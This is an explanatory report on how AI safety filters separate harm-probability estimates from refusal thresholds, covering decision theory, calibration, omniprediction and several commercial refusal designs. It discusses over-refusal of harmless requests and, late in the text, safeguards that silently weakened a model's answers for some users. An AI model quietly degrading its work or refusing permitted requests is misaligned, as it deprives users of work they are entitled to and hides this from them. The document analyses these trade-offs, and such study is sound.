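# Separating risk estimates from action thresholds in AI safety

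## What does it mean to separate estimating a risk from choosing how cautious to be?

A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. An action threshold is the level of estimated risk at which a system takes a precaution, such as refusing a request, pausing, or calling in a person. An AI safety system needs both in some form. Engineers can combine them by training one component to decide directly whether to refuse a request, which builds the level of caution into that component. They can also separate them by building an estimator that outputs a number and a rule that acts on it.

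Suppose someone asks how a common piece of malware gets past a virus scanner, and a filter estimates a 5% chance that an answer would lead to harm. Given that estimate, a homework helper for children refuses, while a tool for professional security researchers answers. Both decisions can be right, because the services use the same risk estimate and differ only in the consequences of a mistake. The children's service loses very little by refusing a harmless question about malware, but a security tool that keeps refusing such questions is close to useless.

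An estimator gives each case a number, called its score. Some scores are probabilities. Others only rank cases, so a case scored 0.8 is more worrying than one scored 0.4 but not necessarily twice as likely to end badly. Wherever the threshold is set, the system will make two kinds of mistake: false alarms, when it takes a precaution against something harmless, and misses, when it fails to take one against something harmful.

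### Where the threshold comes from

Write p for the probability that a request is harmful, C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. A service that refuses loses only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. A service that answers loses only if the request was harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

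(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which is the form in which Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the rule. Adding p × C_FA to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs leaves p alone on one side:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm matters, so a false alarm can count as 1 unit. Suppose a miss counts as 50 units for the children's service and 4 units for the security tool.

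| Service | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of refusing at 5% | Expected cost of answering at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's service | 50 | 1/51, about 2% | 0.95 | 2.50 |
| Security research tool | 4 | 1/5, or 20% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The same arithmetic turns a threshold back into a ratio, so anyone who picks a threshold for a probability has also picked how much worse one error is than the other, even if they never thought about it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not below that, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This is the same ratio as the security tool's. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* gives a ratio of about 19 for a threshold of 5%, and about 2.33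 for a threshold of 30%. Thresholds above one half make sense when an unnecessary precaution is worse than a miss. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, calculates a threshold of 0.8 for a case in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. A system that automatically closes customers' accounts might also need a threshold above one half.

The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is doubtful for refusals, because refusing does not always prevent the harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general threshold, which replaces each cost with the difference between the cost of acting wrongly and the cost of acting rightly in the same circumstances. Suppose that refusing a harmful request averts only a fifth of the damage, because the child finds the same material with a search engine. Answering then costs 50 and refusing costs 40, so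 refusing avoids a cost of only 10. The threshold rises to 1/11, about 9%, so the children's service should now answer the request, even though its estimated risk is still 5%.

### Severity

Severity enters the formula through C_miss, the loss from a miss, and not through the probability that something goes wrong. The worse the harm, the larger C_miss is, and the lower the probability at which a precaution is worth taking.

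Elkan's example of a bank screening card payments shows how far this can move a threshold. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. By the rule, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. At a 5% chance of fraud, it should approve the small payment and refuse the large one, which it couldn't do with a single probability cut-off for both.

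Commercial AI filters differ in whether they consider the severity of harm as well as its probability. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for developers who use its Gemini models, describes filters that rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and block content based on that rating alone. It gives the example that "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" may seem more severe. Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for its cloud customers, describes separate probability and severity scores for each kind of harm. The default method in the programming interface blocks content when either score reaches the chosen level.

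That is better than ignoring severity, but it is not expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. The setting that blocks only "high" ratings allows a response with medium probability and medium severity but blocks one with negligible probability and high severity, even though the first may well carry the greater expected harm.

### Calibration

The formula compares a threshold with a probability, so it works only if the estimator's score can be treated as a probability. The estimator must therefore be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the requests it scores at 5% turn out to be harmful, and likewise for other values. If only 1% of the requests scored at 5% are harmful, the children's service will refuse them at an expected loss of 0.99 each, when answering would have had an expected loss of 0.50.

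Calibration doesn't guarantee that an estimator can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If one request in a hundred is harmful, an estimator that assigns every request a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) also notes that a perfectly calibrated model can be useless in terms of accuracy. Still, calibration is enough to justify the formula. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a decision maker who sees only a calibrated score can do no better than to treat it as the true probability and apply the usual threshold. Someone with more information might do better.

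A service that will only ever use one threshold doesn't need every probability to be accurate. It only needs to know which score corresponds to its threshold and to order cases correctly. Elkan observes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple statistical method, usually give probabilities that are too extreme but tend to rank cases correctly, so he recommends finding the right cut-off by experiment. When the costs change, so does the threshold, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that using one classifier at several cost ratios requires calibration, at least implicitly. How accurate an estimator must be to serve every possible threshold is a harder question, with its own theory.

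### What a better estimator changes

Moving a threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed cases, and vice versa. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains why, using the example of eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cut-off in that range misclassifies some eyes.

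A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for each possible threshold, the share of harmful cases the system catches against the share of harmless cases in which it raises a false alarm. A threshold that nothing triggers sits at the bottom left, and one that everything triggers sits at the top right. At the top left corner, the system would catch every harmful case with no false alarms. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, and so how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more harm. A better estimator, whose scores for harmful and harmless cases overlap less, moves the curve towards the top left, so the system can catch more harm with the same number of false alarms.

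Swets and colleagues illustrate two points on one curve with figures for breast cancer screening. At a threshold of 5%, the screen catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women. At a threshold of 2%, it catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%.

The better point depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common the harm is. A request filter with the same two pairs of rates might receive 1,000 requests, 60 of them harmful. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% would catch 9 more harmful requests and refuse 282 more harmless ones. At the children's service, where a miss counts as 50 units of loss, the change prevents 450 units and adds 282, so it is worth making. At the security tool, it prevents 36 units and adds the same 282.

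An ROC curve has two limitations that matter for AI safety. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an estimator can have an excellent curve and poor calibration. The curves of two estimators can also cross, in which case neither is better at every false-alarm rate. Provost and Fawcett show three classifiers, each of which catches the most cases under a different limit on false alarms. An engineer who picks an estimator before anyone has settled the threshold may therefore pick the wrong one.

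### Origins

The distinction between estimating a risk and choosing how cautious to be is older than machine learning. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a general theory of statistical decisions, published in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated a statistical procedure as a rule for choosing actions and evaluated it by the losses that follow. Signal detection theory developed at about the same time from work on electronic signals such as radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. Psychologists adopted it in the 1950s to study human perception, and David Green and John Swets wrote the standard account, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Its central method is to measure how well an observer can tell signal from noise separately from how readily the observer reports a signal.

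Other fields have since borrowed that approach. Clark, Benjamin and colleagues use it in *Eyewitness Identification and the Accuracy of the Criminal Justice System* to keep the ability to tell guilty from innocent suspects separate from the relative costs of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. In machine learning, Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* divides classification into an inference stage, which produces probabilities, and a decision stage, which uses them. Elkan similarly recommends training the classifier on the data as they are, then computing decisions from its probabilities and the costs.

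### What the split is supposed to buy

The most concrete benefit is that a threshold can change without retraining. Bishop compares this with a system that learns to map inputs directly to decisions. If the relative seriousness of different errors changes, the owner of such a system has to retrain it, while the owner of a calibrated estimator only has to change one number. Google's filters work this way. A developer writing dialogue for a violent video game can loosen the setting for dangerous content without changing the model.

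Engineers can also correct a probability when harmful requests are rarer in use than they were in training. They often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a realistic sample would contain too few harmful ones to learn from. Suppose a model trained this way gives a request a 90% probability of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1, but only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in use. Multiplying the odds by 1/999 lowers the probability to about 0.9%, below the threshold of either service above. The correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in use as in training, and that harmless requests do too. Attackers who change their wording break that assumption, and adjusting the threshold cannot fix this.

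A second benefit is that the separation helps show whether a filter needs a better estimator or a different threshold. Suppose one filter catches 84% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones, while another catches 98% and refuses 50%. Averaged over the two kinds of request, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves, which signal detection theory uses to measure discrimination, is about two standard deviations for both filters. So both distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well, but the second refuses on weaker evidence. Raising its threshold would be easier than building a new estimator, which a manager who saw only the averages might order.

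This kind of tracing needs many cases. If the children's service refuses a harmless request that its estimator put at 3%, neither part has necessarily failed, since 97 in 100 requests with that estimate should be harmless. We can tell whether the estimator is off only by checking how many of all the requests it put at around 3% were harmful.

The third benefit is accountability. The people who build the estimator are responsible for whether its probabilities match what happens, and the people who set the threshold are responsible for the relative weight it gives to misses and false alarms. This is useful partly because that weighting often goes unstated. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the trade-off they have made, or are unaware of it. People disagree about whether the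 estimate itself is free of such value judgements.

Separate controls do not guarantee that anyone deliberately chooses how cautious to be. In recent Gemini models, the adjustable filters are off unless a developer turns them on, and Google does not let developers change some blocks, such as those on content that endangers children. The settings run from "block few" to "block most", with no percentages attached, so a developer who had worked out a 2% threshold would have to find the matching setting by testing. Swets and colleagues remarked in 2000 that researchers had made relatively few attempts to evaluate methods for choosing a threshold, compared with the work on accuracy.

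## When can one estimate serve every level of caution?

People often use one risk estimate for several decisions. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives the example of a ten-year forecast of heart trouble, which doctors may use to decide both whether to prescribe a drug and whether to carry out a procedure. Similarly, an AI company may supply one harm estimator to both a homework helper and a security tool, without knowing which thresholds future customers will want. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what such an estimator has to get right. Others think it is better to find out the threshold first and train the estimator for it.

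### Why the true probability serves everyone

Consider a group of requests that share every feature an estimator can observe. If a fraction p of them is harmful, then p is their true probability of harm given the available information. As with refusing and answering, the expected loss from any action depends on these requests only through p. A service that knows p can therefore choose the action with the lowest expected loss. If it does so for every such group, no other rule based on the same features can have a lower expected loss.

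*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any loss function, meaning any way of scoring how bad each combination of action and outcome is. But p is hard to learn because most combinations of features turn up once or never. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) cites a classical result that, if we assume only that risk changes smoothly with the features, the error can shrink no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)), where k is the number of features and n the number of examples. With ten features, halving the error could take about 4,000 times as much data, and a typed request has far more than ten.

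### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is much easier to achieve but guarantees much less. Suppose that 90% of requests carry a 1% risk and the other 10% carry a 91% risk. Overall, 10% of requests are harmful, so an estimator that gives every request a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated. With this estimator, a service with a 20% threshold blocks nothing, and one with a 5% threshold blocks everything. The losses below are for 1,000 requests, with a false alarm counting as 1 unit.

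| Threshold | Cost of a miss | Total cost using the constant forecast | Total cost using the true risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 400 | 45 |
| 5% | 19 | 900 | 180 |

Moving the threshold cannot separate the two kinds of request, because the estimator gives every request the same score and so discards the information that would have distinguished them.

### Multicalibration and omnipredictors

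In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stronger property, multicalibration, to make forecasts fair to many overlapping groups of people. An estimator is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated inside each of them. Suppose the requests above with a 91% chance of being harmful are the ones that contain working attack code. If the collection includes that group, the constant 10% forecast fails, because 91% of the group's requests are harmful.

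Gopalan and colleagues extend the idea from groups to any collection C of functions of the request, such as its length or a toxicity score. They require the covariance between each function and the outcome to be within a tolerance α of zero among requests with the same forecast. Once we know the forecast, no function in C then helps much to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For the constant forecast and a function that equals 1 for attack code and 0 otherwise, the covariance is 0.091 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.081.

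They then define an omnipredictor, which is a single predictor f that does well for every loss function ℓ in some family. Formally, for each ℓ there must be a function k_ℓ such that

average of ℓ(y, k_ℓ(f(x))) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(y, c(x)) over all c in C, plus δ

where x is the request, y is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and δ is a small error. The left side is the average cost of acting on the forecast. The right side is the average cost of the best rule in the comparison class C, and that rule may be a different one for each loss.

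Their main theorem is that a predictor multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for C. Engineers train the predictor f once, without choosing a loss. Each service later supplies its own k_ℓ, which needs no further data. This function picks the action with the lowest expected loss, taking the forecast as the true probability. For refusals, it is just the threshold set by the losses from misses and false alarms. The theorem covers loss functions that are convex in the action and whose slope never exceeds some limit B. These include losses that weight misses and false alarms unequally, if we let the action be the probability of refusing.

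The proof starts with all the requests that have the same forecast, say 10%. A competing rule from C may take different actions on different requests in this set, but multicalibration ensures that its average action is almost the same for the harmful requests as for the harmless ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing the varied actions with their average therefore increases the loss very little, if at all. That single action can do no better than the one the service already takes, which is the best single action for a set that is 10% harmful.

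### How much the guarantee is worth

For losses of this kind, the error δ is 2αB, so it grows with B, the cost of the worse mistake. To guarantee an excess cost of at most 0.01 units per request, α can be no more than 0.00125 for the security tool, where a miss costs 4 units, and 0.0001 for the children's service, where a miss costs 50. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare, very costly harms that worry AI safety researchers most.

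The value of this guarantee also depends on the comparison class C. Doing as well as the best rule in C is worth little if every rule in C is bad. But an omnipredictor can do things that no single member of a simple class can. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two features, in which the risk is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The line x₂ = x₁ separates cases above 50% risk from those below it, and the line x₂ = 4x₁ does the same for 20% risk. These lines point in different directions, so no single linear score works for both thresholds, even after recalibration. An omnipredictor for the class containing only x₁ and x₂ comes close to the lowest possible loss at every threshold.

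Even if C contains a toxicity score, multicalibration for C does not guarantee a result as good as the simple rule "refuse when the toxicity score is above 0.7". An engineer who wants that guarantee has to add such cut-off rules to C. The original theorem also fails for some non-convex losses.

Finally, a probability is enough only when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose one request will certainly cause 10 units of damage, while another has a 1% chance of causing 1,000. Both have an expected harm of 10 units, but a company that can absorb losses of up to 50 units would treat them differently. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, study how many numbers a forecast of an amount must contain to serve a family of loss functions. For convex loss functions with limited slope, it needs roughly 1/ε^(2/3) numbers,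 where ε is the acceptable error, or on the order of 100 for an error of 0.001. The running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with this count.

### Faster algorithms and weaker requirements

Multicalibration needs a lot of data. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a less demanding route. It starts from an imaginary world where the forecasts are exactly right, so acting on them is optimal by definition. If the service's policy and each competing rule have nearly the same average loss in the real world as in the imaginary one, acting on the forecasts must be nearly optimal in the real world too. Ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy together ensure this. Multiaccuracy requires the forecast errors to be uncorrelated with a set of test functions, but only across all requests together, rather than separately at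 each forecast value.

Even so, the number of examples this method needed grew as 1/ε^10, where ε is the error, according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025). Halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data, against 4 times for a model trained on one known loss. The paper's algorithm closes almost all of that gap, and it covers all convex losses, all losses with limited slope and many others. Instead of full calibration, it requires that, for every possible threshold, the predicted number of harmful cases roughly match the actual number, both among cases with forecasts above the threshold and among those below it.

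This algorithm produces a randomised predictor, so the same request could get different estimates on different occasions, which would make a refusal hard to explain or audit. Gibbs and Tibshirani remove the randomness and keep the near-optimal data requirement. They use the fact that any loss for which honest probabilities are the best forecasts is a mixture of simple threshold decisions, each with its own penalties for misses and false alarms. They also prove that, by the usual measure of calibration error, calibration and multiaccuracy together require more data than omniprediction. Checking calibration requires many cases with the same forecast, which favours an estimator with few distinct values, while multiaccuracy requires finer distinctions. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) includes an algorithm that forecasts cases one at a time and learns from each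 outcome before forecasting the next.

In October 2026, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor need not be calibrated. It need not even be right on average. Suppose requests have several yes-or-no features, each set by an independent coin flip, and a request is harmful exactly when an odd number of the answers are yes. No single feature helps predict whether a request is harmful, so if every rule in C looks at only one feature, a constant forecast of 50% is an omnipredictor. A forecast of 50% for every harmless request and 100% for every harmful one is also an omnipredictor, because moving a forecast towards the truth never increases the expected loss. This second forecast averages 75%, although only half the requests are harmful.

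An estimator can therefore support good decisions at every threshold, compared with the rules in C, and still mislead anyone who reads its numbers as probabilities. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a stronger property rules this out: the forecasts must correctly predict how much better the service will do by acting on them than by following each rule in C. Under mild conditions, this property is equivalent to a form of calibration combined with multiaccuracy. A company needs it to report its risk level to a regulator or to work out in advance the losses under a new threshold.

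### The case for training towards one threshold

An estimate built to serve every threshold may serve many that a particular service never uses. Decision-focused learning, also called end-to-end learning, instead trains a model to minimise the loss from decisions based on its predictions. The best argument for it concerns models too simple to be accurate everywhere, since their errors do no damage if they fall far from the threshold.

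Suppose a low-compute filter counts the warning signs in a request and uses a straight line to estimate the risk from that count. Requests with zero, one and two signs are equally common. The middle column below gives the line with the smallest squared error, and the last column gives a line that an engineer has adjusted for a 20% threshold.

| Warning signs | True risk | Best-fitting line | Line adjusted for a 20% threshold |
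|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 25% |

The adjusted line has more than three times the squared error of the best-fitting line. But at the 20% threshold, the best-fitting line wrongly blocks requests with one sign. If a miss counts as a loss of 4 units, the best-fitting line's total loss over 300 requests is 160. The adjusted line's total is 110, the same as if decisions were based on the true risks.

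The adjusted line works poorly for a second service that uses a 50% threshold because it treats both errors as equally bad. At that threshold, the line blocks nothing and produces a loss of 90 units, compared with 50 for the best-fitting line. It also gives a 25% estimate for requests that are harmful 70% of the time, which is useless as a statement of risk. A model with a separate estimate for each number of warning signs would work perfectly for both services without adjustment.

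In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) describes a similar case, a choice between two roads, in which the better-fitting line puts the switching point at 4 instead of about 1. Liu adds that new data are most useful near the switching point, because farther away the right decision is already clear. For a filter, that would mean spending most of the labelling budget on borderline requests.

The approach has worked outside the laboratory. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports a randomised trial with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers and tries to keep them engaged. The group without the new methods had 1,765 drops in engagement. A system that predicted first and then chose whom to help prevented 181 drops, or 10%, while a decision-focused one prevented 560, or 31%. However, the trial involved allocating limited help, which is harder than comparing one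 score with one threshold.

A test closer to a risk filter gave much weaker results. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, trained models to maximise net benefit. This is the share of cases that are correct alarms minus the share that are false alarms, with false alarms weighted according to the threshold. Because net benefit jumps whenever a score crosses the threshold, they trained on a smoothed version, starting from an ordinary model. They compared this with ordinary training on 72 combinations of dataset and threshold, using 44 datasets. The scores below are scaled so that 1 is perfect.

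| Type of model | Ordinary training | Training for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, the simplest | 0.5669 | 0.5765 |
| Generalised additive models, which fit a curve for each feature | 0.5921 | 0.5625 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 |

Threshold training improved only logistic regression, raising its score by 0.0096, and the 95% confidence interval just included zero (−0.0001 to 0.0193). The improvement tended to be larger on datasets where XGBoost beat logistic regression by more, which fits the theory that threshold training compensates for a model that is too simple. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost with ordinary training raised the score by 0.1076, about eleven times as much as threshold training did.

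### When each approach wins

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, mathematically compare training a model for the decision with estimating first and deciding afterwards. The result depends on misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the real pattern. Training for the decision is less likely to lead to large losses when misspecification is large enough, but estimating first can be safer when the model is nearly right. Liu explains that estimating first has this advantage because turning predictions into decisions discards information. For a service with a 20% threshold, estimates of 3% and 19% lead to the same action, so a model trained on decisions alone learns nothing from the difference between them.

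Training for the threshold therefore makes most sense when a service has one stable threshold and has to use a simple model, perhaps because it must check every message with little computation. If the service can run a more flexible model, the results of Gorgels and colleagues suggest trying that first. Ordinary training is better when several services share an estimator, when the relative harm of different errors may change, or when people will read the scores as probabilities. A supplier with many customers can also aim for multicalibration if it can name the relevant groups and rules in advance. None of these methods protects against kinds of request missing from the training data, or against users who change their behaviour in response to the threshold.

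One compromise is to train the model in the ordinary way and then recalibrate its scores near the threshold. Gorgels and colleagues tried this on data from 3,781 people in the Framingham heart study. At a 5% threshold, recalibration raised the net benefit of logistic regression from 0.1271 to 0.1274, while training for the threshold lowered it to 0.1266. The gain is tiny, but the original estimator remains available for anyone who needs a different threshold.

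## How do refusal policies separate judging harm from declining a request?

Developers have built refusals into AI chatbots in four main ways. They differ in where harm is judged and in what someone has to change to make the system stricter or more lenient.

### Four ways to build a refusal

In the simplest design, developers train the chatbot to imitate good responses to a collection of requests, and some of those responses are refusals. The chatbot then answers or refuses new requests without producing a risk score. Its level of caution depends on which requests the developers paired with refusals. This design needs no second system, and the chatbot can use the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse. But when it refuses something harmless, nobody can tell from the reply whether it misjudged the risk or was too cautious.

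Judging harm and declining a request are easier to tell apart when a separate classifier scores requests and blocks those that pass a cut-off. Anthropic puts classifiers around its Claude Fable models to catch dangerous requests and outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which in this report's terms means it lowered the action threshold.

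Using several classifiers can make a system stricter without anyone touching a cut-off. If two classifiers each flag 5% of harmless requests, independently of each other, a system that blocks whatever either one flags will block 9.75% of them. The reduction in misses may be smaller than engineers hope. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI safeguards, proves that the chance of every classifier missing the same dangerous request is at most

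γ + (1 − γ) × (the individual miss rates multiplied together)

where γ is the chance of a shared failure, such as a gap in training data that all the classifiers have in common. Two independent classifiers that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%. With a 1% chance of a shared failure, the limit rises to about 1.25%, and adding more classifiers can never bring it below 1%.

The third design defines harm in a document instead of through the classifier's training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models, which anyone can download, that label content by reasoning from a policy the developer supplies. The model returns a label with its reasoning, and the developer decides what to do with content that has that label. A new policy takes effect as soon as the developer supplies it. Anthropic also writes rules for its classifiers, but uses them to produce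 training data, so changing the rules requires retraining. Its 2026 revision of Fable's biology classifier took several weeks.

Despite this flexibility, policy-reading models do worse on complex tasks than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. On OpenAI's internal test of labelling content under several policies at once, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. An item counts as right only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. OpenAI recommends the policy-reading models when developers have too few examples to train on, or care more about explainable labels than about speed.

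A written policy can also combine the risk estimate with the action threshold. For example, "Flag anything that could help an attacker" both defines a harm and sets a very low threshold for acting on it. A developer who wants to separate them could use the policy only to assign a category and severity level, then set the action in ordinary code.

The fourth design lets an operator adjust how often a model refuses when the model itself decides whether to refuse. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Neel Jain and colleagues put a marker at the start of the refusals in a model's training data, so that the model learned to produce the marker before refusing. An operator can then change the refusal rate without retraining by raising or lowering the chance that the marker appears, for example by allowing it only when the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. With one marker per category, an operator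 can be strict about illegal acts and relaxed about questions the model may not know the answer to.

However, the marker's probability reflects how often similar requests were refused in the training data, not how often they lead to harm. If the people who prepared the data refused too readily, the probability will overestimate the risk.

| Design | Where the judgement of harm happens | How to change the level of caution |
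|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Inside the model, with no separate score | Retrain on different examples |
| Separate classifier | In the classifier's score | Move the cut-off |
| Policy-reading classifier | In its reasoning about a written policy | Rewrite the policy, or change the action attached to each label |
| Refusal tokens | In the probability of the refusal marker | Move the cut-off |

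### Options between answering and refusing

A system that can only answer or refuse must do one or the other even when it is unsure whether a request is harmful. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced an alternative, called safe-completions, with GPT-5. OpenAI trains the model to be as helpful as it can while keeping its output within a safety policy, rather than to judge whether the user's intent is bad. If a user asks about a subject with both good and bad uses, the model might explain the general principles and leave out the details that someone could act on. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were safer, especially on such subjects, and more helpful than models trained to either comply or refuse.

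Both can improve at once, as the security tool from earlier illustrates. Fully answering a harmful request carries a loss of 4 units, and refusing a harmless one carries a loss of 1. Suppose a partial answer carries a loss of 1 unit if the request is harmful, because it leaves out most of what an attacker needs, and 0.2 if the request is harmless.

| Estimated risk | Expected cost of a full answer | Expected cost of a partial answer | Expected cost of refusing |
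|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The tool should now answer in full when the estimated risk is below about 6%, answer partially up to about 44%, and refuse above that. At 20%, the old threshold, answering in full and refusing have the same expected loss, and a partial answer has less than half as much. The risk estimator is unchanged, but its estimates are now compared with two thresholds. With safe-completions, training builds both thresholds into the model, so an operator gets the partial-answer option but no setting to adjust it.

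Anthropic uses a second model as a middle option. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model. In the summer of 2026, Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same practice for the next version, which redirects requests for help with research biology, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits to Opus models.

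Passing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it reduces the harm of a false alarm, which justifies a lower threshold, but the size of the reduction depends on the user. Someone who wants a blood test explained loses little when Opus answers instead of Fable, while a drug developer may lose the whole benefit of the better model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concedes that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

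At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic also tried safeguards that could weaken the model's answers, without telling users, when they used it for work on building advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After critics objected that a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible. Hidden limits may be harder for an attacker to get around, but they also make it harder for the affected users, who are best placed to report false alarms, to notice them.

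Eslamimehr's design sets out a wider range of responses: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that suggests an alternative, an internal review, and the start of a pre-authorised incident process. For each response, the system calculates a catastrophic risk K from 0 to 1. It rules out any response whose K is above a fixed ceiling. Among the rest, it chooses the one with the smallest burden in needless refusals, lost privacy, reviewers' time and delay. If every response is above the ceiling, it chooses the one with the lowest K.

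The calculation includes a separate number, ε, for doubt about the estimator:

K = (1 − ε) × (expected loss according to the estimate) + ε × (worst possible loss)

Suppose the estimated chance of catastrophe is 2%, a full answer would then mean a loss of 1, and the ceiling on K is 0.03. If the operator trusts the estimator completely, K is 0.02 and the system may answer in full. If the operator sets ε to 0.03 because the requests may have changed since the estimator was trained, K rises to 0.049 and the system may not answer in full. A limited answer with a worst loss of 0.2 has a K of about 0.01, so it is still allowed. Raising ε makes the system more cautious without changing the estimate or the ceiling. The ceiling is less flexible than a threshold based on costs, because the same limit applies however much a request matters to a legitimate user.

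### The same model with two levels of caution

Anthropic's two most powerful models are a clear current example of safeguards that depend on who has access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

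Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The high-risk dual use category covers tasks such as developing exploits, which security professionals do every day. Anthropic observes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It planned to block these requests until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. This case resembles the children's service and the security tool, except that vetting users changes the risk estimate as well as the threshold.

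Who is asking is therefore evidence about the risk. Suppose a request's wording is ten times as common among attackers as among defenders. If 1 in 100 people who ask the general model about this subject is an attacker, the risk is about 9%. If vetting reduces that share to 1 in 2,000, the same wording has a risk of about 0.5%. A system with a 5% threshold for everyone would refuse the general model's users and answer the vetted ones.

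Vetting also changes how much harm a refusal can do, because refusing a security team may stop it from fixing a serious flaw. Anthropic does not say how much of the difference between Fable and Mythos comes from each source. Whatever the split, Anthropic can offer two levels of caution without training two large models.

### The Expected Harm study

A refusal policy can also go wrong by accounting for only part of the risk. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expected Harm* that safety tests focus on the severity of a harm and neglect how easily someone could cause it. Their measure of expected harm multiplies severity by the chance that the user carries out the harm, given the model's response.

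The study used an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, to rate requests for severity and for execution cost, which covers the skill, money and equipment needed. On the cost scale, writing a threatening message scores 1 and developing a biological weapon scores 5. The study treats probability as falling when execution cost rises, but does not estimate the probabilities. On 115 requests that people had also rated, the model's cost score matched theirs 68% of the time and was within one point 96% of the time.

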